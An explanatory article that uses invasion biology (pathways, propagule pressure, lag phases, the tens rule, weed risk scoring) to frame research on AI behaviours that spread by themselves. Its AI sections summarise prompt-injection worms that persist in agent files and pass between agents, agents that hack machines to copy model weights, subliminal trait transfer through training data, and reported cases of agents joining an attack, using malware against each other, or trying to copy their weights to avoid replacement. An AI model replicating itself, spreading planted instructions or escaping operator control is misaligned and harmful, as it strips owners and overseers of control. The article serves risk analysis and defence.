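# Lessons from invasive species management for containing AI behaviours that spread by themselves

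## What does it mean for an organism, or an AI behaviour, to spread by itself?

An alien species is a plant, animal or microbe that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, outside its natural range. It is called invasive if it establishes itself there, spreads and does harm. Biosecurity agencies try to keep such species out or remove them early, and they usually have to act before anyone has measured a new species' effects. People who build and run AI systems face a related problem when a fault in one system can copy itself into others through the messages, data and files the systems exchange.

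The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses research on nature for its member governments. In its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) counted more than 37,000 alien species that have established somewhere in the world, and found evidence that more than 3,500 of them cause harm. They put the yearly cost at over $423 billion in 2019, of which only 8% was spending on management and the rest was damage.

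### The stages of an invasion

Zoologists used to describe an invasion as a series of stages, and botanists as a series of barriers. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged the two descriptions into four stages, each with one or two barriers that a species has to cross.

- Transport: the barrier is geography, such as an ocean or a mountain range, and people carry the species over it.
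- Introduction: the barrier is captivity or cultivation, meaning the cage, fence or garden hedge. Many stowaways skip this barrier, because people release them straight into the new environment without knowing it.
- Establishment: individuals have to survive and then reproduce. A population can breed and still die out if deaths outnumber births over the years.
- Spread: offspring have to disperse, and then cope with the environment where they land. Places further from the point of arrival tend to differ more from it, so a spreading species has to establish again and again under new conditions.

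The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, has reached different stages of invasion in different places. Cage birds that escape in Britain soon die. On the island of Tresco, off south-west England, a free-flying flock bred between 1972 and 1975, apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida the birds spread quite widely and then declined for unknown reasons. Because of cases like this, Blackburn and colleagues classify populations at a given place and time rather than whole species.

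The framework also leaves out harm. An alien animal can do damage without establishing a population, as a single fox did when it reached Garden Island in Western Australia, and some widespread aliens seem to do little harm. IPBES notes that ecologists generally define invasion without reference to harm, while policy documents include it. The difference matters because observers can often see that a species is spreading well before they can measure its effects. An agency that waits for proof of harm may miss the years when removal would have been cheapest.

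### Pathways, vectors and the number of arrivals

A pathway is the route and set of processes by which a species reaches a new place. A vector is the carrier on that pathway, and can be living or non-living under IPBES's *Glossary definitions*. Shipping is a pathway, and one of its vectors is the ballast water that a ship takes on in one port and discharges in another. Ships also carry organisms on their hulls and in their cargo, so one pathway can have several vectors.

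Propagule pressure is the number of individuals that arrive and how often they arrive. Small populations die out easily, through bad weather or because mates fail to find each other, so more arrivals make it more likely that some survive. Memmott, Craze and colleagues tested this in New Zealand with a psyllid, a small sap-feeding insect introduced to control a weed. They made 55 releases of two to 270 insects each along a 135-kilometre line. Six years later they found psyllids at 22 of the sites. Larger releases did better, but only the first year accounted for their advantage. A colony that survived that year had a 96% chance of lasting, as long as nothing destroyed the site. Some releases of only two or four insects survived for five years.

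Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) pooled 11 experimental studies in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* and also found that larger founding groups were more likely to establish. Ten times as many founders meant about 11 times the odds of establishing (95% interval 7 to 18.5). If ten founders had a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, a hundred would have odds of about 11 to 4, or a chance of nearly three in four. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 individuals, and Cassey and colleagues conclude that managers need to cut releases to fewer than ten individuals to have some confidence of preventing establishment.

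Records of bird releases make even that advice look optimistic. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (Moulton and Cropper, 2019) found no link, across 227 releases of two to ten birds, between the number released and whether they established. A re-analysis of the paper's data, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, found a strong positive link using a regression on the individual releases. Both results can hold if numbers matter mainly above ten. But 64 of the 227 small releases succeeded, more than a quarter. Unrecorded failures may inflate that share, but a great many would have to be missing for the risk from releasing a handful of birds to be negligible.

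Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, distinguishes the supply of arrivals from a species' own fertility. Some populations persist only because people keep bringing in more individuals, and they fade when the supply stops. A population that replaces its own losses persists without new arrivals, so managers have to deal with the population itself. Only this second kind of population spreads by itself in the full sense, even if people introduced its first members.

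### The lag phase

The lag phase is the time between a species' arrival and its rapid spread. Brazilian peppertree reached Florida in 1898 as a garden ornamental, and people planted it widely. According to UF/IFAS, the agricultural institute of the University of Florida, almost 60 years passed before it became invasive. Lags differ greatly between species. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2024), in *Curbing the major and growing threats from invasive alien species is urgent*, report that lionfish spread fast and have immediate effects, whereas the effects of alien trees can take decades to appear.

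Some lags have a temporary cause, such as a run of cold summers or a poor fit to local conditions that natural selection gradually corrects. Others are just the early stage of steady growth, which looks slow. To tell the two apart, *Population growth lags in introduced species* compares the growth of 36 introduced populations of hoofed mammals with the predictions of a simple exponential model. A manager watching a small population rarely has the data for such a comparison. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, advises managers to assume that any invader could do harm, because a long lag is a poor guide to what it will do later.

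### The tens rule

In 1996 the ecologists Williamson and Fitter proposed a rule of thumb for how many species get through each stage. In Pearson's account, about 10% of arriving species survive in the wild for a time, about 10% of those establish, and about 10% of the established species become pests, so about one in every thousand arriving species becomes a pest.

Later tests of the tens rule have mostly found rates above 10%. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, followed freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread. *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* gives an average establishment rate of 63% for 123 aquatic species introduced into six European countries. For plants,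 Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, found that on average 17% of established species do harm when measured by country, and 25% when measured by continent. In well-sampled regions the share ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%, with higher rates on islands and in the tropics. The 10% figure still roughly fits some places, such as the north-eastern states and provinces of North America, where the average is 11.1% according to NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary of the same study.

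These numbers do not all measure the same step. Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, and Pfadenhauer and Bradley counted species that do harm. There is also a bias in the records, which Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, tried to measure. Nobody writes down most failed introductions, and people report invasive species more readily than harmless ones, so success rates come out too high. (Williamson is one of the two authors of the tens rule.)

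Other gaps push the estimate down. The IPBES count of invasive species leaves out species that nobody has studied and species still in their lag phase. Its totals imply that a little under a tenth of established alien species are invasive, but because of these omissions they support the rule less than they appear to. The useful quantity for an agency is the base rate, the share of all candidates that would turn out harmful if admitted. The evidence shows that no single base rate applies to every place and group of organisms.

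### Four ways an AI behaviour can copy itself

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on text. Whoever holds the weights can run or copy the model. Some developers keep theirs private, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A running model responds to the text it receives, called a prompt. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running code, reading files or sending messages. One agent's output can therefore end up in another's prompt.

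A self-propagating AI behaviour is one that causes the same behaviour to appear in further systems. If a company releases a faulty model and a million people encounter the fault, the fault is widespread but has not propagated itself. Every copy got it from the company, and a corrected release can end it. Much the same is true if people keep pasting a harmful instruction into one system after another, as gardeners once kept planting peppertree. A behaviour spreads by itself if existing cases would keep producing new ones after the original source had stopped. The behaviour need not be harmful, and a useful working method could spread in the same way.

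Such behaviours differ in what gets copied, and the experimental evidence differs a good deal between them.

An instruction can pass between agents as text. One agent reads the instruction in a message or document and, in following it, copies it into something other agents will read. The copy may be exact, and it lasts as long as the text stays in a prompt, a stored memory or a shared document.

A habit or plan can spread between AI agents without fixed wording. Agents working on the same project can see each other's code, notes and results, and one agent may adopt a shortcut or scheme it finds there. The wording can change each time an agent adopts it, so a filter that searches for a known phrase may miss it.

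A trait can spread from one model to another through training data, because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. The trait is then in the new model's weights, so clearing the prompt or the memory does not remove it. This kind of spread is slow because each step takes a training run.

An agent with enough access could also copy a model's weights to another machine and run the model there. This is the closest equivalent to an organism reproducing, because the copy has all the behaviours that the weights hold. It is also the most demanding method, because it requires a large file transfer and suitable hardware at the other end. For an open-weight model, the agent would not have to steal the files, which are already public.

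The four stages of an invasion fit these cases loosely.

| Stage | Barriers for an organism | Counterpart for an AI behaviour | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography | Text, data or weights leave the system where the behaviour arose | Isolated networks, limits on access |
| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation | A system in ordinary use reads or loads them | Closed test environments, filters |
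| Establishment | Survival, reproduction | The behaviour lasts in the new system and produces copies | Refusal by the model, cleared memory, lack of hardware |
| Spread | Dispersal, environment | Copies reach systems of other kinds, with other owners | Few connections, differences between models |

The barriers for organisms are based on long field observation, while the AI columns are an analogy. The stages can also merge. An instruction in a document that many agents share leaves one system and enters another almost at once, much as a stowaway insect reaches a new region without ever being held in captivity.

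### Doubling time and reproduction number

The doubling time is the time that a number of cases takes to double. Starting from N₀ cases, with doubling time T, the number after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

A weed that starts as two plants and doubles every year reaches about a thousand plants after nine years and about a million after nineteen. If surveyors don't notice it until there are a thousand plants, their records will show nothing for nine years and then rapid growth, although the growth rate never changed. Memmott and colleagues explain the lag in their psyllid populations this way, and add that small releases appear to lag for longer for the same reason.

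The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. The number of cases tends to grow when R is above 1. When R is below 1, every chain of cases dies out, and the average chain contains 1/(1 − R) cases including the first, or five cases if R is 0.8. New cases will keep appearing even then if new introductions continue, so a steady supply of cases does not prove that something is spreading by itself. When R is above 1, a control has to block a share of 1 − 1/R of all transfers to bring R down to 1, which is one transfer in six when R is 1.2 and two in three when R is 3.

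R contains no measure of time. To get a doubling time from it, one also needs the generation time g, the interval between a case and the new cases that it causes:

T = g × ln 2 / ln R

With R at 1.2, cases double every 3.8 generations. That takes less than four hours if agents pass on an instruction once an hour, but almost two years if a trait passes through training data once every six months.

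Even a successful invader does not keep doubling. In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and within three decades the species had invaded Europe. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* recounts how the ecologist Skellam plotted the square root of the area they occupied against the year and got a straight line. The edge of the range was moving outward at a steady speed, so the area grew with the square of time, which is slower than doubling at fixed intervals. Muskrats have to cross the land between rivers. This limit on growth may be weak or absent for AI systems on a common network, because messages between agents don't have to travel overland.

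## What has been shown to spread between AI systems?

Researchers have made instructions, whole models and hidden traits pass from one AI system to another, nearly always on their own test networks. Many of these experiments show a single successful copy, but fewer show a copy making further copies, which a behaviour must do to spread by itself.

### Instructions passed between agents

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi first demonstrated spread between AI systems in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. Their worm, Morris II, was text in an email. It targeted email assistants that save incoming messages and look up relevant ones when drafting a reply. If an assistant looked up the infected email, the worm led the model to copy the text into its reply. The recipient's assistant then saved that reply and could spread the text in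 the same way.

Morris II ran on simplified assistants, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that it worked only as long as an assistant kept retrieving the infected message. Their own worm, called ClawWorm when it first appeared in March 2026, lasts much longer. It targets OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in text files and loads them at the start of each session. It also exchanges messages with other agents in group chats and on sites such as Moltbook, a social network for agents. The worm arrives in one of these messages. If the agent writes the worm's text into its own instructions, it follows that text in every later session and sends it on to other agents.

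Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five language models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks for the infected agent. A trial counted as a success only if the text stayed in the agent's instructions, the harmful task ran after a restart and the agent passed the text on. All three happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The success rate was 82% for add-ons from OpenClaw's public registry of agent skills, 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three attempts.

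In another 90 trials, the text was still in place after five restarts every time, and no agent removed it. Some agents blocked the harmful task but still passed the text on. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". An operator who watched only for harmful actions would miss these carriers.

The team also let infections run from agent to agent for up to five steps. Chains averaged 4.8 steps when they used skills and 3.0 when they used direct messages. A skill file stays the same at every step, but each agent has to write a direct message anew. The wording of these messages weakened along the way, so a directive from a coordinator might end up as a suggestion from a peer.

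To estimate what the worm could do among 40,000 agents, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent contacts five others in every round of messages. This gives an initial reproduction number of 4.2 (5 × 0.84) for the most susceptible model and 2.0 for the most resistant. Projected infections level off at 37% to 58% of agents even if operators clean up half of all infected agents every round.

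The success rates were measured in experiments, but the figure of five contacts was not. All the agents ran on one physical machine and communicated through a simulated chat channel. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can change, stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations the team examined had the necessary controls switched on.

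Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether this kind of spread depends on one product. They examined three open-source agent systems, which they leave unnamed while the makers work on repairs. They found 31 files across the three systems that an agent could write to and would later read back into its prompt. Many agents wake on a schedule to check a list of pending tasks. If the worm's text is in that list, the next check triggers the next transmission, so nobody has to act after the first message. The worm produced three-step chains on each system and also crossed from one system to another.

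Zha and Wang then took away some of the agents' permissions. Agents that could not write files still passed the worm on but did not keep it, while those that could not send messages kept it but did not pass it on. In terms of the invasion stages, establishment depended on permission to write files, and spread depended on permission to send messages.

Zha and Wang also used language models to search for texts that keep their effect after another agent has summarised or reworded them. These texts did better than ordinary ones, so the weakening that Zhang and colleagues saw in direct messages may not reliably limit spread. The evidence is thinner than for AgentWorm. Zha and Wang report that the attack worked every time with two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both are small and were old by late 2026. They also leave many detailed measurements to a later version.

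### Models copied to new machines

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran early tests in which AI agents copied whole models. An open-weight model from Meta made a running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. The team later tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves, including some with models small enough for a personal computer. The agents in these tests had to install and start the copy, but they already had access to the place where it would run, so they did not have to break in.

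In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could also break into the machine they copied a model to. They instructed the agents to find a flaw in a web application on another machine, obtain login details, copy a model across and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. The Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights.

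| Model running the agent | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
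| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their rates. That is reasonable if a person is behind the attack, because the person can try again or reword the request. Refusals matter more for understanding what a model would do by itself, but these tests do not address that because the prompt told the agent to replicate. Air and colleagues cite other work on this question, including experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced.

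Some of the copies made further copies. In one chain, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. But in repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the second step succeeded only 9% of the time and the third 6%. At 6%, a copy would have to try about 17 similar targets to produce one new copy on average. The targets were easy, with one simple flaw each and no defences.

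In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured how a worm spread through a whole network. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so administrators can stop it by repairing the flaws those methods exploit. The researchers' worm uses an open-weight model to work out a method for each machine. The model is small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. If a captured machine has a suitable GPU, the worm installs another copy of the model. On weaker machines it installs only the rest of its software, which sends queries to a copy of the model on another machine. Switching off one machine therefore does not stop the rest.

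The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines per run and installed itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent in each run averaged about five generations, and the longest in any run was seven. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the team did not rely on its logs alone and checked every machine independently.

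Only 44% of individual break-in attempts succeeded, but the worm still spread because new copies kept trying the machines that earlier copies had failed to enter. Propagule pressure works similarly, in that repeated arrivals make up for each one's low odds of success. When given published information about flaws that became public after the model's training, the worm also exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts.

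The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, rather than doubling at regular intervals. The growth then slowed as the easy targets ran out. On their website, Guan and colleagues put the time to reach half the network at about five days. That is slower than an ordinary worm, because the model has to answer hundreds of queries for each target.

These figures come from a network that favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known flaw, none ran software to detect or block attacks, and the network had no internal divisions. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic division would substantially limit the worm's reach. In the main runs the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. In a separate test of this, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded. The team had also written a good deal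 of software around the model, including ready-made tools for installing a copy. The results show what people can build with a small model, but not whether a model could do the same without that software.

A copied model may not need a powerful GPU, which few household devices contain. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested cheaper hardware for the AI developer Anthropic. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of device. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes another of their tests, in which they linked 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-word message would take about a quarter of an hour.

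Zhou and Freeman also tested replication on eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall. The model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. But they had left open the devices' debug port, which lets developers control a device, and it required no authentication. They therefore treat the result as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

GLM-5.2 is also larger than the models Zhou and Freeman consider for such devices. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, and think the number of copies could then double within days.

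Some devices in ordinary use have exposed debug ports. SC Media's *New Android RAT uses worm to target exposed ADB services* (2026) describes conventional malware that scans for these ports and installs itself, with reports of infections from October 2024 onwards. The malware carries prepared keys to log in, and finding a port does not guarantee access. Access would probably be harder for an AI model using the same pathway than it was for GLM-5.2 in the test.

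### Why some security experts see little practical danger

In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly values the research but expects the results to look far less alarming in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. The criticism applies equally to the network that Guan and colleagues built and to Anthropic's open ports. None of these teams ran its agents against people or software trying to stop them, so nobody knows how much defenders would lower the success rates.

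Other experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving files of hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, also thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too much computing power. Watkins is more concerned about human attackers than about AI systems roaming the internet.

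The size argument is strong for the leading models but weaker for small open-weight ones. At two bytes per parameter, the model that went from Canada to India takes up about 54 gigabytes, and compressed versions are smaller. An agent also may not need to send the file between machines. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, although nobody had suggested it. On a network monitor, that might look much like an employee installing a model.

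Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author, told The Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. The experiments do not show that this point is close, because they had no defenders and most chains failed within a few steps. They do show that Claude improved from 6% to 81% on the same task in nine months, so an estimate of the danger based on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

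### Traits in training data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with that trait.

1. They told a model in its prompt that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
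3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The original model chose the owl about 12% of the time, and the student chose it more than 60% of the time. Harmful traits also spread. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers in earlier training, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its students still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

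Putting the lists in a model's prompt did not have this effect. The trait seems to pass through the changes training makes to the weights, rather than through a message that a model could read in the numbers, so a filter that looks for suspicious content would find nothing.

In these experiments the trait generally passed only when teacher and student were the same base model before the extra training. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no consistent effect on a Qwen student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, apparently because OpenAI had trained them from the same starting weights.

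Cloud and colleagues explain this dependence with a mathematical result, which a simplified version makes easier to follow. Let **a** be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J**a**. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

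**b** = c Jᵀ J **a**

where c is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

**a** · **b** = c |J**a**|²

Because a square cannot be negative, a small training step never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, and usually moves it closer, whatever the data are about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the square no longer appears and the guarantee does not hold. The result covers only one small step and does not predict how much of a trait the student will acquire.

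Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teacher models with different traits would have written different things. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to more realistic training data and got traits to pass between different models, including to GPT-4.1. Having another model reword every example did not prevent the transfer.

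Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, selected examples from existing datasets instead of having a teacher model write new ones. Models trained on the selected examples acquired preferences or personas that the examples did not openly contain. This also worked on models with different designs. The mechanism may differ from the one behind the number lists, since ordinary sentences can carry faint hints of a trait. Even so, developers can no longer rely on using a different base model to keep a trait out.

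Cloud and colleagues tested a single transfer, from a teacher model to a student model. For a trait to spread by itself, the student's output would have to end up in the training data of other models, and their output in the training data of still more. Developers decide when that happens and which text to use, so people still do much of the spreading, as gardeners did with Brazilian peppertree.

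### Personas that users pass on

In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong about chatbot personas whose users help to spread them. Lopez collected public posts, many of them on Reddit, by people who had long conversations with ChatGPT, mostly using GPT-4o. The personas shared themes such as spirals and the awakening of AI consciousness. Some users posted prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others posted long texts that seemed meant to preserve a persona or get into future models' training data.

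This is weak evidence that the personas spread from person to person. Millions of people were using the same model, which could have produced similar personas independently in many conversations. Lopez worked from posts that people chose to make public, which can't show how common the personas were or how many people tried a seed without result. The users also read each other's posts and may have borrowed the vocabulary themselves.

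A better test would compare new users who had pasted in a seed with similar users who had not. It would also help to know whether the personas kept appearing in conversations with other models once GPT-4o was no longer available. Lopez's examples do show people copying prompts to spread the personas, which is one necessary step.

Agents might eventually do this copying without users. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers agents that copy the text defining their personality but not the model's weights. An OpenClaw agent already keeps such text in a file, which is tiny compared with a model, and the copy could run on whatever model is available where it arrives. The essay also discusses Moltbunker, a project that advertises a network where agents could run copies of themselves, but says it is probably a cryptocurrency scam. The essay describes self-copying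 as a possible danger and reports no actual case.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

There is no good public evidence of a model copying itself from machine to machine outside experiments. Guan and colleagues never ran their worm outside its isolated network, and Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that a full replicator did not yet exist. The instruction worms were also run only in test environments, although the AgentWorm tests used unmodified software that thousands of people use.

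Plans and habits have come closer to spreading by themselves between AI systems. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board during a security test the month before, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on a real company. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three agents had to convert the same software into different programming languages and ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic had designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use, but that behaviour may have been the conflict between agents rather than the use of malware. Only the malware copied itself in this experiment, not the agents' readiness to use it.

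Visible traits have passed between commercial models through training data. In December 2023 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request on the grounds that it would break OpenAI's rules. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that some of it had accidentally got into Grok's training data. This was a single step from one model to another, and xAI could see and correct it. Hidden traits like those Cloud and colleagues studied would be much harder to notice, so the absence of known cases is not very reassuring.

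Persona prompts have circulated among real users from the start. No one yet knows whether they created new cases or only gave people a way to describe what their chatbots were already doing.

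## How do border agencies screen a plant whose effects are unknown?

Nobody knows what effects most of these AI behaviours would have outside a test network. Border agencies face a similar problem when someone wants to import a plant that has never grown in their country. Since 1997 Australia has used a weed risk assessment (WRA), a scored questionnaire, to predict whether a plant will become a weed.

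The Department of Agriculture's *Weed risk assessments frequently asked questions* describes the application process. An importer looks the species up in an online database of import conditions and, if it isn't there, sends the department a form with any information they have about it. Staff check the scientific name to make sure they assess the right species. An assessor then looks for answers in books, journals and databases, and another scientist reviews the result. The importer pays nothing. A reply takes around three months, according to EPPO, the plant health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean.

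### The questions and the score

The questionnaire has 49 questions in three groups. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reprinted the guidelines for answering them in *Workshop exercises and discussion*.

- History and climate (13 questions): whether people have domesticated the plant, whether it suits Australian climates and whether it is a weed elsewhere.
- Undesirable traits (12 questions): for example, whether it has thorns, poisons animals or forms dense thickets.
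- Biology and reproduction (24 questions): what type of plant it is, and how it reproduces, disperses and persists.

Most answers add a point, subtract one or leave the score unchanged, but a few count for more. A water plant gets five points because it can choke rivers and lakes. A highly domesticated plant loses three because breeding tends to remove weedy characteristics.

The total decides the outcome. The cut-offs appear in the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*:

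- below 1, the department accepts the plant
- from 1 to 6, it refuses the plant until it can evaluate it further
- above 6, it rejects the plant.

The designers chose these cut-offs by scoring 370 species, from serious weeds to useful crops, as if none of them had reached Australia yet. The scores of serious weeds and harmless plants overlapped, so no cut-off could separate them completely. They set the lower cut-off so that no serious weed in the test would get in, and accepted that some harmless plants would be turned away or delayed.

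An unanswered question usually scores zero, but the effect of that zero depends on the question. A plant gains a point if it produces viable seed and loses one if it doesn't, so an unanswered question falls halfway between. It gains a point for having thorns but loses nothing for lacking them, so leaving the question blank counts the same as answering no. A little-known plant can therefore score low only because nobody has recorded its bad traits.

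One safeguard is that assessors must answer at least ten of the 49 questions: two on history and climate, two on undesirable traits and six on biology and reproduction. If they can't, the plant needs further evaluation whatever its score. This minimum is low, though, and in principle a plant could get in with ten reassuring answers and the other 39 questions unanswered.

For a plant that needs further evaluation, the department tells the importer which facts are missing and records the species as "not permitted entry due to insufficient information". It will reassess the plant if someone supplies new information.

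### A worked example

*Melastoma malabathricum* is a tropical shrub that usually grows 1.5 to 3 metres high. Every answer in its assessment for Hawaii appears in Plant Pono's *Melastoma malabathricum* (2018), on a Hawaiian website about choosing plants that will not become invasive. Hawaii uses a slightly modified version of the Australian questionnaire with the same cut-offs. (Australia would not need to assess this species, which is native to its north.)

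| Group of questions | Answers that changed the score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Grows in a broad range of climates (+1); native to the tropics or subtropics (+1) | 2 |
| Weed elsewhere | Established outside its native range (+2); weed of farming or forestry (+4); has close relatives that are weeds (+2) | 8 |
| Undesirable traits | Grazing animals avoid it (+1); tolerates many soils (+1); forms dense thickets (+1) | 3 |
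| Plant type | None: it is not a water plant, a grass, a nitrogen-fixing woody plant or a plant with bulbs or tubers | 0 |
| Reproduction | Viable seed (+1); can fertilise itself (+1); reproduces within a year (+1); does not regrow from fragments (−1) | 2 |
| Dispersal | People spread it by accident (+1) and on purpose (+1); birds spread it (+1); seeds survive being eaten (+1); wind does not spread it (−1) | 3 |
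| Persistence | Seeds last over a year (+1); tolerates cutting, cultivation or fire (+1); herbicides control it (−1) | 1 |
| Total | | 19 |

The shrub scored 19, well into the reject range, even though the assessors left 11 of the applicable questions blank. They left some blank because the evidence was weak. For example, extracts from the shrub stopped radish seeds from germinating in a laboratory, but the assessors did not count this as proof that it suppresses neighbouring plants in the wild.

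The assessors also had to choose between conflicting sources for other answers. One source lists the shrub as native to the Seychelles, while another lists it as invasive there. The assessors answered no to the question on shade tolerance, although a paper they quote calls the species shade tolerant. None of these choices affected the outcome, since the score would have to fall by 13 points to leave the reject range.

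Two other Hawaiian scores show how widely plants' ratings can differ. Chimera and Clifford (2012), in *Hawaii-Pacific Weed Risk Assessment*, give 14 for *Miconia calvescens*, a tree that has invaded wild habitats in Tahiti, and −5 for frangipani, a common garden tree. Frangipani's irritant sap and tolerance of many soils raise its score, but it is not a recognised pest elsewhere, grows poorly in shade, needs a specialist pollinator and does not spread naturally from broken pieces.

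### Why a plant's record elsewhere counts so much

The shrub got 8 of its 19 points from the questions on whether it is a weed elsewhere. These questions carry extra weight because a plant's invasion of another country provides evidence that no laboratory trial could. In the test on 370 species, a plant's status in Australia was also more closely related to its history and climate match than to its physical traits.

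A plant that overruns farms in wet tropical lowlands may do little in a desert, so assessors multiply the points for a bad record abroad by a factor based on how well the climates match. The factor was 2 for the shrub in Hawaii. At that factor, a known weed of both farmland and natural habitats gets eight points, enough for rejection unless other answers lower the total.

Missing climate data can raise the score. If nobody has run a computer comparison of the climates, under the guidelines assessors enter the highest value for the match. By contrast, missing information about thorns favours the plant.

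A species can have a clean record because it never established in the wild despite being planted in many countries, or because people never moved it at all. The questionnaire scores these cases differently. On the Hawaiian scoring sheet, a plant loses two points if people have introduced it repeatedly and it has not established. It loses none if nobody has introduced it anywhere, because its ability to spread in a new place is untested.

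The system then scores a plant with no history on its biology, climate range and relatives. These can be enough for a rejection. The *Melastoma* shrub would still score 11 without the points for its record elsewhere. But much of what botanists know about its seeds and dispersal comes from research on it as a weed. An obscure plant with the same biology would probably have more unanswered questions and a lower score.

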